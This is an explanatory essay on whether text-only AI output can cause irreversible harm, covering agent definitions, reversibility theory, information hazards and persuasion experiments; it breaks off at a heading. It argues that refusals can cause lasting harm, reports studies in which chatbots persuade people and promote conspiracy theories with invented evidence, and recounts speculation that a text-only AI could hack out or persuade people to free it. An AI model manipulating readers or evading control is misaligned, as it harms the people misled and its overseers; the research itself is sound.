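# Irreversible harms from AI systems that only produce text

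## The view that text output can be corrected

The output of a text-only AI system has no effect until a person or another program uses it. With early chatbots, a user typed a question, got an answer and decided what to do with it. Because of this gap between answer and effect, people who write laws, company policies and research papers about AI often treat a chatbot's mistakes as correctable. They worry about permanent damage mainly from AI systems that can act by themselves, for instance by sending money or deleting files.

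Whether this view is right affects which systems get close oversight. A wrong answer is easy to correct if the reader spots it in time, but it is much less clear what anyone can correct once the reader has swallowed a pill, published an accusation or learned a dangerous technique. A harm is irreversible if no available step restores the earlier state or one close to it, though the idea has several formal definitions. The question is whether text alone can lead to such harm and, if so, whether separate rules for chatbots and for systems that act still make sense.

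### Chat models, agents and tool calls

Most of these systems run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chat model is a language model that answers a user's messages and takes no other action. An agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to reach a goal. The software developer Simon Willison similarly writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*).

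Suppose a user wants to cancel Thursday's dentist appointment. A chat model replies with instructions or a draft message to the dentist. An agent also writes text, but in a fixed format that names a tool (the calendar) and an action (delete the three o'clock event). The program around the model, called a harness, recognises the format, deletes the event and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model continues, perhaps with a request to email the dentist, until it reaches the goal or the harness stops it. Each of these requests is a tool call, which is output that software carries out as a command.

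A model produces text whether it runs in a text-only system or in an agent. The two differ in what the surrounding software does with the text, and the same model can run in a text-only system on one website and in an agent on another. "Text-only" therefore describes how a whole system is set up, and a developer can change that in an afternoon by connecting a tool.

Other sources define "agent" differently, or not at all. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from the definition in the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, where an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which covers nearly everything. Russell told Scientific American, in *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, that AI researchers have for decades viewed all systems as agents, some of them very simple. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the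 EU's AI Act does not define the word.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, uses a much narrower test. To be included, a system had to work with little supervision, handle vague instructions, and pursue a broad goal without step-by-step guidance, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It also needed write access to a computer, meaning that it could change things there. Of these requirements, write access matters most for reversibility, because a system that can only read a calendar cannot delete anything from it.

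### Products that blur the line

Web search is the mildest complication. A chat model that looks something up may make several tool calls in a row, so it is already an agent by Willison's definition. But it only fetches and summarises pages, which is roughly why Staufer and colleagues separate chat with web search from the browser agents in their index. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) usefully sorts tools by whether they permit perception (such as searching the web), reasoning, or action (such as sending an email). A chat model whose tools only permit perception is still a text-only system for most purposes, although its search queries leave the system and may carry a user's private details.

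Memory can also make errors harder to correct. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes older chatbots, which keep nothing between conversations, from chat assistants with both memory and tools. If an assistant has memory, a wrong detail from March can shape an answer in June, when the user has forgotten where it came from. The release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) describe a memory feature that draws on past chats. Users can review and correct a summary of what the system remembers, but the summary may be incomplete, so a user could check it carefully and still miss the error.

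Text output can also be code. Suppose a user asks a chat model for a short program to tidy up a folder, then pastes the answer into a terminal and runs it. If the program deletes the wrong files, they are as lost as if an agent had deleted them. The model only wrote text, and the user ran the code by hand, where an agent's harness would have run it automatically. Staufer and colleagues distinguish chatbots, which often do harm when people act on the output, for example by deploying malicious code that a model wrote, from agents, which can do harm directly. The distinction is real, since the user could have read the program first, but that is little protection for somebody who can't read code.

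Commercial products now mix all of these. In July 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT Work to its chatbot, an agent that acts across a user's apps and files. The user decides when it must ask for approval, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The desktop app's labels were fairly clear at first, with Chat for quick questions and Work for completing whole tasks, but by October they no longer were. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that the most expensive model in the Chat tab got better at using plugins and tools, and could run several agents in parallel on parts of one task. Later that month users on every plan, including the free one, could connect an iCloud calendar and have ChatGPT update events in it. The company had also introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations.

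In early November, OpenAI was planning to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work tabs (Mangalam, 2026, *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*). By the end of the month, the merged version had begun to reach a small group of subscribers, and a wider release was due in December (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter*).

Such a product may answer one message with text and respond to the next by changing the user's calendar. Users can't tell much from the product's name about which it will do. The distinction between text and action still holds, but it applies to a particular output in a particular set-up, and depends on whether software carried out the output as a command or only displayed it until a person used it.

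### Why a chatbot's errors look recoverable

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), of Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility, clearly state the view that text can be corrected. Their paper, *Designing for Doubt*, argues that agents should pause before a tool call when they lack necessary information or permission, and explains why by contrasting agents with chatbots. A chatbot's failures are informational, such as bad advice, an invented fact or a misread question. The paper calls these failures "visible and recoverable" because a person who reads the answer can spot the mistake, then correct the model or ignore the answer. Nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent's failure may be a deleted record, a submitted form or a completed payment, which rewording the output can't undo.

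They give three reasons why agents are different. Many of an agent's actions are hard to reverse, and an early action can limit which corrections are possible later. Uncertainty also builds up. If an agent guesses at step two, every later step depends on that guess, whereas a chatbot can still hedge. And the agent usually goes ahead without recording its uncertainty or giving a person a chance to step in.

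The strongest argument for this view is that every harm from a chat model has to pass through a person's decision. That person reads the answer in ordinary language before anything happens, and can weigh it against facts about their own life that the model doesn't have. They can wait a week, ask a doctor or look the matter up elsewhere, and each new message is another chance to catch an earlier mistake. People have long received unreliable information from books, newspapers and relatives, and have mostly been trusted to use their own judgement. On this view, it would be odd to treat a wrong sentence from a machine as more dangerous than the same sentence from a neighbour.

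I think most of this is right for most conversations.

The view that text output can be corrected combines two claims. The first, that text changes nothing until somebody uses it, is true of text-only systems by definition. The second, that readers will notice an error before using the text, is a claim about people, and it could hold for a historian checking a date but fail for a frightened patient. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian take the second claim as a premise, since their subject is agents. There may be other good reasons to watch agents more closely than text-only systems, such as their speed, but the argument from reversibility depends on readers noticing errors in time.

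### One wrong sentence about a medicine

A man with back pain who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask a chat model whether he can also take ibuprofen. If the model answers, "Yes, ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin," the answer is false, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding.

He might ignore the answer and take nothing, because the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet warns against the combination. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe this case, and they are clearly right about it.

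Or he might act on it. He asked because he didn't know, so nothing in the sentence looks wrong to him. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) calls this pattern, in which the system gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it, the "confidence trap". The paper classes it as an invisible failure, meaning that something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of a problem. What happens next depends on luck and timing. If a pharmacist catches the mistake after two days, he stops taking the tablets and probably comes to no harm. If he has a bleed in the brain first, the pharmacist's correct advice comes too late to help.

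He might also repeat the chat model's reassuring answer to his sister, who takes warfarin too, and post it in an online group for heart patients. When the pharmacist corrects him, he can phone his sister and delete the post, but he can't find the people who already read it or the person who copied it into another group. Correcting the original conversation wouldn't help these readers.

In the last version, the patient never reads the sentence, so he can't notice the error. A clinic uses a text-only system to write summaries of patients' medicines, and this man's summary lists no problem with ibuprofen. The clinic's prescribing program takes the summary as input and omits its usual warning. The language model has made no tool call, yet its sentence has disabled a safety check. Software or another AI model that uses a model's text in this way is called a downstream system. Potts and Sudhof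 expect most exchanges with AI systems to soon be of this general kind, between one AI and another with no person directly involved.

These four outcomes suggest what has to go right for text to be correctable. A correction is any later step meant to undo the effect of a text, such as a rebuttal, a retraction or a deletion. It works fully when four conditions hold:

1. Someone notices the error.
2. The correction comes before anyone acts on the text.
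3. The correction reaches the people affected.
4. The correction undoes the effect.

The list comes from the medicine example and is used here to assess the evidence that follows. It is not an established standard. Three of its conditions have close counterparts in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways agents fail their users. These failures include errors that nobody detects, errors that somebody notices too late to intervene, and effects that are hard to reverse or repair. The taxonomy links these problems to growing autonomy, because a user who isn't following each step has fewer chances to see or stop anything. It is therefore reasonable to expect more of these problems from agents, but the man with the sore back experienced all three with no agent involved.

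The conditions are not equally important. The second is stricter than it needs to be, since the man who stops after two days had acted on the error and the correction still worked. If the first or third fails, the harm remains for as long as nobody notices the error or nobody passes the news on, which may be a week or forever. The harm is irreversible only when the fourth fails for every available correction. The same test can show that an agent's error is reversible. If ChatGPT moves a calendar event to the wrong day and the user notices that evening, the user can move it back in a few seconds.

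### Routes to harm and kinds of evidence

Text can do lasting damage in several ways, which make different conditions for correction harder to meet. A correction can't make people forget dangerous information, such as how to grow a pathogen, or private information, such as someone's diagnosis or home address. Persuasion can change a belief, or even a memory, in ways that may outlast the correction. Emotional harm can build up over months of conversation and, in the worst cases, end in death. A false accusation can cost someone a job before any retraction appears. Text that other software uses can take effect before anyone has seen it.

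No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theory can define irreversibility and explain why it should change a decision, but not how often it occurs. Randomised experiments can show that a text caused a change in people, though usually over days or weeks, and only with harms mild enough for an ethics board to allow. Technical tests can show whether developers can remove something from a model, or whether a downstream system will act on bad text, but only under conditions the testers chose. Usage data show how common a type of conversation is, but rarely what happened to the person afterwards. Medical records show what happened to a patient, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Court cases often contain the fullest account of a single harm, sometimes with long extracts from the conversation, but a complaint is one side's allegation, and a settlement can end the case before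 a court decides what caused the harm.

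## What makes a harm irreversible

A travel website books a flight for a customer and then finds no hotel room for the same dates. It can delete its own half-finished record of the trip, but the airline may charge a fee to cancel the seat. Database engineers have worked on clean-up problems like this since the 1980s. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, carry the engineers' approach over to agents and sort every action an agent can take into four classes:

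- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, change nothing outside the agent, so nobody has to undo them.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that created a file can delete it again.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a later step can leave things in an acceptable state. The agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket and lose the fee.
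- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or none at a bearable price. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that a user's freedom to change plans halfway through a task depends on what the agent has already done, however capable the agent is. For example, no model can unsend an email. The proof is a few lines long because each case follows from the definitions, so it clarifies the problem more than it adds new knowledge.

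The researchers also ran 1,008 trials with simulated tools, in which an agent planned events, arranged travel or published reports and its instructions changed partway through. When the agent went back only as far as the first action that conflicted with the new instructions, its results scored about as well as when it started over (3.07 against 3.17 out of 5), and it discarded 0.8 completed steps per run instead of 11.4. The classes are useful for planning, but the researchers had labelled each simulated tool with its class, so it remains unclear how easily anyone could label real ones.

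### Where text fits

Zhai and colleagues exclude single-turn chat from their definition of an agent. They treat the text an agent writes to itself while reasoning as fully reversible, because the program can delete it from the model's context and continue as if the model had never written it. Deleting text does not undo its effect on a person who has already read it.

Once text reaches a reader, whether anyone can undo its effect depends mostly on its content. Sending an email counts as compensable in the scheme. If the email gives the wrong time for a meeting, a two-line correction is enough. If it tells an employer about a worker's HIV diagnosis, a second email can't undo the disclosure. The agent has used the same tool in the same way in both cases, so labelling tools would not distinguish them.

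The scheme also uses "irreversible" more narrowly than most people do. Suppose a man loses his job over a false accusation and wins damages three years later. He can't get the three years back, so the harm is irreversible in the ordinary sense, but it is also compensable to the extent that the money makes up for it.

It is hard to say how far money can make up for a loss. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, if the available remedy falls short, or perhaps if outsiders can never know whether it does. Some goods also differ in kind from money, as Sunstein argued in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). People who mourn an extinct species don't mean that it was worth a very large sum. The death of a child is an even clearer case, because courts award money for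 it but nobody thinks the money restores what the parents lost.

### The value of waiting

An irreversible choice removes the chance to act on what people learn later, a disadvantage that is easy to overlook when weighing pros and cons. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed this problem for environmental policy in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the example of a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to clear-cut logging. If the authorities preserve the forest and later learn that the timber matters more, they can still log it. If they log it and then learn how much people valued the forest, they cannot undo the decision. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

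Economists now call the advantage of waiting quasi-option value. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Arrow and Fisher derived it for a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes, so it doesn't depend on aversion to risk.

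In a simple two-period example, a company must decide whether its chat model should explain a certain laboratory technique. The explanation is worth 1 to students and researchers in each period. There is a 10% chance that the technique is dangerous, in which case it does 20 worth of damage in the second period if people still have the explanation. At the start of the second period, everyone learns whether the technique is dangerous.

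Suppose first that the company releases the explanation and can recall it. It gains 1 in the first period. In the second, there is a 90% chance that the technique is harmless and the explanation brings another 1, and a 10% chance that the company withdraws it and gains nothing:

1 + (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 1.9

If the company can't recall the explanation, the first period is the same. But in the dangerous case people go on using it, so the second period brings the usual benefit of 1 along with the damage of 20, which makes −19:

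1 + (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −19) = 0

If the company waits, it gains nothing in the first period and then releases the explanation only if the technique is harmless:

0 + (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9

So the company should release the explanation at once if it can recall it (1.9, against 0.9 for waiting), and wait if it can't (0.9, against 0 for releasing at once). The benefits, the damage and the odds are the same in both cases.

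The quasi-option value here is 0.9, all of which comes from what the company learns while it waits. If it waited but learned nothing, release in the second period would be worth (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −19) = −1 on average, so the company would never release and would end up with 0.

Waiting can be right even when release looks worthwhile. If the damage were 15, release without recall would be worth 1 + 0.9 + (0.1 × −14) = 0.5. Release would pass a simple cost-benefit test because 0.5 is above zero, but waiting is still worth 0.9. In this version, two economic measures with similar names have different values. Quasi-option value is still 0.9, because it measures what learning is worth to a company that waits. Option value, as defined in investment theory, is the net advantage of waiting over releasing now, which is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource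 economics*, sets out the exact relation between the two.

Real recalls are rarely certain to work or certain to fail. If the damage is again 20 and a recall works with probability r, the same arithmetic makes release worth 1.9 × r, which is better than waiting only when r is above about 47%. If any of the four conditions for correction fails, r is lower. This happens, for example, when a reader never hears that the company withdrew the explanation.

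The example also assumes that the company can find out about the danger without releasing anything. For chat models this is often doubtful, because companies learn much about misuse by watching what users do. If nobody learns anything during the wait, the argument for waiting fails. The company might learn enough from a limited release to a few dozen vetted researchers, provided that the researchers keep the explanation to themselves.

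### Seriousness and the cost of refusing

Sunstein objects to talk of irreversibility on the grounds that every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. A pulled wisdom tooth is also gone for good, yet nobody thinks pulling one calls for special precautions. Even for losses that people do care about, the line between reversible and irreversible is blurred. Forests can regrow, for example, but restoring them costs money, so it is often more useful to ask how much reversal would cost than whether it is possible.

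On this view, permanence matters because it makes a serious harm worse, and a trivial permanent harm needs no special rule. A chat model that recommends a dull film wastes an evening the viewer can't get back, but regulators can safely ignore that harm. In the worked example, if the dangerous technique did 2 worth of damage instead of 20, the damage would be just as permanent, but releasing the technique without recall would be worth 1 + 0.9 + (0.1 × −1) = 1.8, twice the value of waiting.

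Sunstein's other objection, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is harder to answer. He argued that the principle in its strongest form forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every course of action carries some risk. A country that gives up coal to slow climate change may build nuclear power stations, which carry their own risks of irreversible harm. In the worked example, the company that waits permanently loses the first period's benefit. If that benefit were 2 instead of 1, releasing without recall would be worth 1, slightly better than waiting.

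A chat model's refusal to answer can lead to irreversible harm, even though refusing can look safe. Suppose a father asks late at night whether the amount of paracetamol his daughter has swallowed is dangerous. She may seem well for many hours, but the antidote works best within about eight hours of the overdose. If the model declines to discuss overdoses and he waits until morning to see how she is, her liver may be permanently damaged, and a better answer the next day would come too late to prevent it.

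Secrecy in research can backfire too. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the apparent discovery in 2013 of a new type of botulinum toxin. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it, so the discoverers kept its genetic sequence out of public databases in case someone misused it. That also limited the number of laboratories that could look for a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin. If the discoverers had been right, their secrecy would probably have slowed the search for a treatment.

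*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should give something up to keep the option of preventing it later. How much they should give up depends on what the precaution itself would destroy. For a chat model, that includes the help it would have given to people like the father.

### Knowledge that nobody can recall

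There is a reason to wait before publishing some kinds of text, such as a company's secrets. The company can usually still publish them later, but it can't make them secret again once it has.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued the ways true information does harm. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He deliberately excluded false information, so correct instructions for making a poison are an information hazard, but the false claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin is not.

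Some hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and others from an idea alone. Once the world knew that a nuclear bomb was possible, other governments had better reason to think they could build one too. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which arise when somebody draws attention to facts that are already public. This can help an attacker choose among countless methods by showing which ones experts fear. For example, Lewis and colleagues write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin its own programme.

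If a chat model picks out the most promising of two hundred published methods, the user learns something that may not be on any of the pages describing those methods. Attention hazards like this weaken the common defence that chat models only repeat what is already on the internet.

Bostrom doesn't argue separately that knowledge can't be taken back, but the reasons are fairly plain. Copies are easy to make, and nobody has a list of who holds one. People can't forget on request, and someone who has understood a technique can teach it without keeping a copy. Trying to suppress information also draws attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

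People can sometimes make information harmless even when they can't take it back. A leaked password is useless once its owner has changed it. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, and other scientists feared that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. Nobody could take the finding back, but according to Lewis and colleagues, some experts saw a benefit, because the paper showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and so prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

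Defences like these can take years, and there may be none against the disclosure of private facts. If a chat model reveals the address of a woman who is hiding from a violent former partner, she can move house, but moving is very expensive and helps only if she finds out in time. If the model reveals her medical history, she can't make a similar change to protect herself.

Text can also do permanent harm just by being read, without enabling anyone to do anything. Bostrom imagines a mother on her deathbed whose only son has died in a distant war. If the letter with the news arrives before she dies, she spends her last days in despair instead of in peace, and no later letter can undo that. Bostrom adds that she might still be better off knowing, because on some views a life goes worse if the person is ignorant of the things that matter most in it.

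He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it didn't exist, because ignorance is often the greater danger, so he doesn't conclude that secrecy is generally wise. That is a sensible default for a chat model answering ordinary questions about medicine or history. The case for it is much weaker for the few answers that could help someone kill thousands of people and that the company can't take back.

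### Systems that only answer questions

Long before ChatGPT, researchers asked whether a very capable AI would be safe if it could only answer questions. Bostrom doubted it in 2011, writing that a superintelligent system with only a text interface might hack its way out or persuade people to do things for it.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines "oracle AI", a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions. The paper reviews ways of controlling an oracle, including physical isolation and the design of its goals, and finds difficulties with each. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle is useful only if people act on its answers, so isolating it leaves its main route of influence open. Its operators could wipe its memory after every question, but they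 would still remember the answers.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more optimistic. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a non-profit that worked on AI risk, he argued that much of the worry came from imagining AI as an agent with goals. He proposed "tool AI" instead, using Google Maps as his model. A tool works out which action would best achieve some aim and shows it to the user along with the alternatives, whereas an agent goes on to carry out the action itself. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from a tool, because it wouldn't want anything. He conceded that it might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first.

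Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that Google Maps is a misleading model. A driver knows what a good route looks like and can judge one at a glance, but a plan for curing a disease might have thousands of consequences, too many to display. The tool would have to select the ones people would care about, which would require a good understanding of human values. Anyone who approved the plan would be relying on that selection.

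Gwern Branwen raised a different problem in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argued that competition would push developers towards building agents, because agents would be more useful than tools and would learn better. ChatGPT's progress from answering questions to editing calendars fits that prediction well.

Much of this debate was about whether machines far more capable than people would manipulate their users. For ordinary mistakes, Karnofsky's concession is the important part. A driver who gets a bad route from Google Maps can usually turn round, but the man taking warfarin may not be able to undo the harm, even if the system that misled him had no goals of its own.

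Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the non-agentic approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would combine a model of the world that generates theories to explain data with a program that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so the system would give probabilities instead of one confident reply. It would aim to explain the world, not to imitate or please people.

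This would help with false answers. If the system had put the probability that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin at 3%, the man with back pain would presumably have asked a pharmacist. But accuracy makes information hazards worse, because correct instructions for growing a pathogen are more dangerous than muddled ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could still misuse a system with no goals of its own. They also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate how likely a proposed action was to cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. A developer could apply the same check to an answer before anyone read it.

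## Experiments on persuasion, false memory and correction

Researchers have used randomised experiments to measure how long a text's effect on a reader lasts and whether a correction removes it. These experiments randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive chatbot or join a comparison group. If the groups are large enough, a difference in their average opinions afterwards almost certainly comes from the chatbot. Participants usually rate a statement or a candidate from 0 to 100, so a five-point effect means the average rating moved by five points on that scale.

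### How long persuasion lasts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee.

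A month after the first of their three studies, the researchers followed up with people who had talked to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The persuasive effect had dropped from 8.8 points to 3.2 (36% of the original) in one set of conversations, and from 9.0 to 3.8 (42%) in another that covered a wider range of issues. The paper calls this durable, which is fair for a nine-minute chat, but more than half of the change had disappeared without any correction.

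Some participants only read a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written. It moved them by 6.1 points at first, about three fewer than a conversation did. Hackenburg and colleagues report in their supplementary tables that the message still had an effect of 3.0 points a month later, only 0.2 points less than the conversation. Any risk from lasting persuasion is therefore not limited to systems that hold conversations.

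Elections are a harder test because most voters already have firm views. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) reports experiments on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 adults talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the conversations moved people by a couple of points, more than a typical campaign advertisement would. The shifts were larger on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal as the study, reports that those shifts reached double digits.

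The researchers contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84% replied. Among those who replied, on average about a third of the shift in candidate preference measured straight after the conversation remained. If everyone who failed to reply had gone back to their original view, the figure would be a quarter.

This method detects small effects well but loses some of the protection of a randomised experiment. It measures whether people whose views shifted kept their new views, and people whose views shift easily may differ from others in ways that also affect their later answers. Lin and colleagues also compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly and estimated that about a quarter of the original effect on candidate preference remained, though the estimate was so uncertain that the remaining effect could have been zero. Vargiu and Nai see the lasting third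 as an answer to critics who expected the shifts to be volatile and unimportant. It does answer them on volatility, but a third of a couple of points is less than one point on a scale of 100, which would matter only in a very close race.

In the longest follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in typed conversations with strangers, who were not told which they were talking to. The AI was more persuasive than ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Debaters who returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and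 message length. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed.

In September 2026 the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 answered, half of them ten months or more after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up, though they analysed it with the same statistical models.

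Together with the one-month results, these figures suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then slowly. If an effect of 12.9 points shrank to 39% of its size every month, only about a thousandth of a point would be left after ten months. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but 1.9 points is far more than steady decay would leave, and a small part of the change seems to last.

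It is harder to say whether an average shift of 1.9 points counts as a return to something close to the earlier state. It surely does if everybody ended up about two points from where they started. But the average would be the same if one person in twenty had moved by 38 points and nobody else had moved. That isn't far-fetched, because 48% of the participants who opposed a policy at the start supported it straight after talking to the AI. The average at ten months doesn't show how many of them had changed back.

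### What people do before the effect fades

People may act on an opinion before it fades. In the last of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, and a comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Claude raised 21.3p more per person than the comparison group gave, over three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6p.

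About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and the same choice. They could detect no effect from either the AI or the canvassers, so the persuasion seemed to have worn off. But the charity still had the money from the first round, including roughly £325 in extra donations from the 1,528 people who had talked to the AI, and changing their minds later would not get it back.

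This experiment harmed nobody, and its stakes were tiny. People gave away part of a small windfall, and they may be much more careful with their savings. Hackenburg and colleagues say the result may not carry over to large or regular donations. They also cite earlier work in which AI persuasion's effects on opinions and on actions were unrelated, so nobody can estimate from the opinion studies how much money a chatbot could raise. Still, a swindler, like a fundraiser, needs the other person to stay convinced until the payment goes through. Realising the truth later doesn't return the victim's money, although a bank may refund it, in which case the harm is compensable.

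Voting works in a similar way. Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. In Canada, the share who said they would vote for Mark Carney rose by 5 percentage points after a conversation with a model that supported him. For his main rival, Pierre Poilievre, the rise was about 7 points when the model was free to use facts and evidence. The study measured intentions rather than votes, and many people change their minds again before polling day. But a conversation the night before an election can still change a vote if its effect lasts until the polls close, and a voter who regrets the choice a month later generally can't take it back.

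This evidence suggests that persuasion is more dangerous for what people do in the first few weeks than for what they believe a year later. Most of the change in belief fades on its own, but donations and votes made in the meantime are not undone. Under the four conditions for correction, a correction would have to come before people act, so waiting for beliefs to fade is not enough.

### Correcting a false belief at once

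In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a correction can immediately remove a false belief. They recruited Americans who could name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. In the first study, with 1,092 people, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Nearly all of the theories were false, so on average the chatbot was about as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued against one.

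Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then received a correction, which lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second study, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 15.4 after the correction, again ending below the starting level. One participant in that study was initially 49% sure that the government spreads chemtrails, supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft, to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after the chatbot argued for the idea with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

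This is strong evidence that people can give up a falsehood they have just learned from a chatbot, but the conditions were about as favourable as anyone could arrange. Before leaving the session, each participant read a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information, and had to confirm that they understood it. A fresh copy of GPT-4o, given the whole transcript and the first chatbot's secret instructions, then rebutted each false claim. Participants had learned the falsehood only minutes earlier, so they had not had time to act on it, repeat it to a friend or forget where it came from.

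Outside a laboratory, a person who picks up a false idea from a chatbot may never find out that it is false. If they do, they will probably learn it from someone who hasn't seen the conversation. For example, a pharmacist who corrects a man taking warfarin won't know which reassuring details the chatbot gave him.

The experiment also does not show whether the correction lasted. Participants gave their final rating straight after it, and Costello and colleagues did not report contacting them again. There was also no comparison group that heard the falsehood without a correction, because it would have been wrong to send people home misled. Some of the drop in belief may therefore reflect participants giving the answer that the notice clearly implied. The first chatbot had also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that never came up in the conversation, but the researchers did not check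 whether those beliefs fell after the correction. They measured belief only in the chosen theory.

Such corrections may last. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that when an AI rebutted a conspiracy theory in conversation with people who believed it, their belief fell and stayed lower for at least two months. Those people had not first heard a chatbot argue the other side, so this isn't quite the missing test, but it is encouraging. *Just the Facts* (2026), by the same researchers, removed features of the AI's rebuttal one at a time. The rebuttal worked about as well when it was half as long, when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and when they received one tailored message instead of a conversation. It became much weaker only when the AI could not use facts and arguments.

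Rebutting false claims one by one also works less well when there are few of them. In a third study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for the theories using only accurate information. This cut its effect by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes refused or ended up arguing against the theory. It still misled people by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which is known as paltering. Even in the first two studies, most of its claims were not clearly false, and the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations, in which a fact-checker could find little to correct, still raised belief by more than ten points.

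Preventing a model from spreading a falsehood may be easier than correcting the falsehood afterward. In the fourth study, the researchers instructed four newer models to promote the theories. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 also had large effects. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. All four models produced only text in this experiment, and their results differed because of how their developers had trained them.

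### Why retracted information lingers

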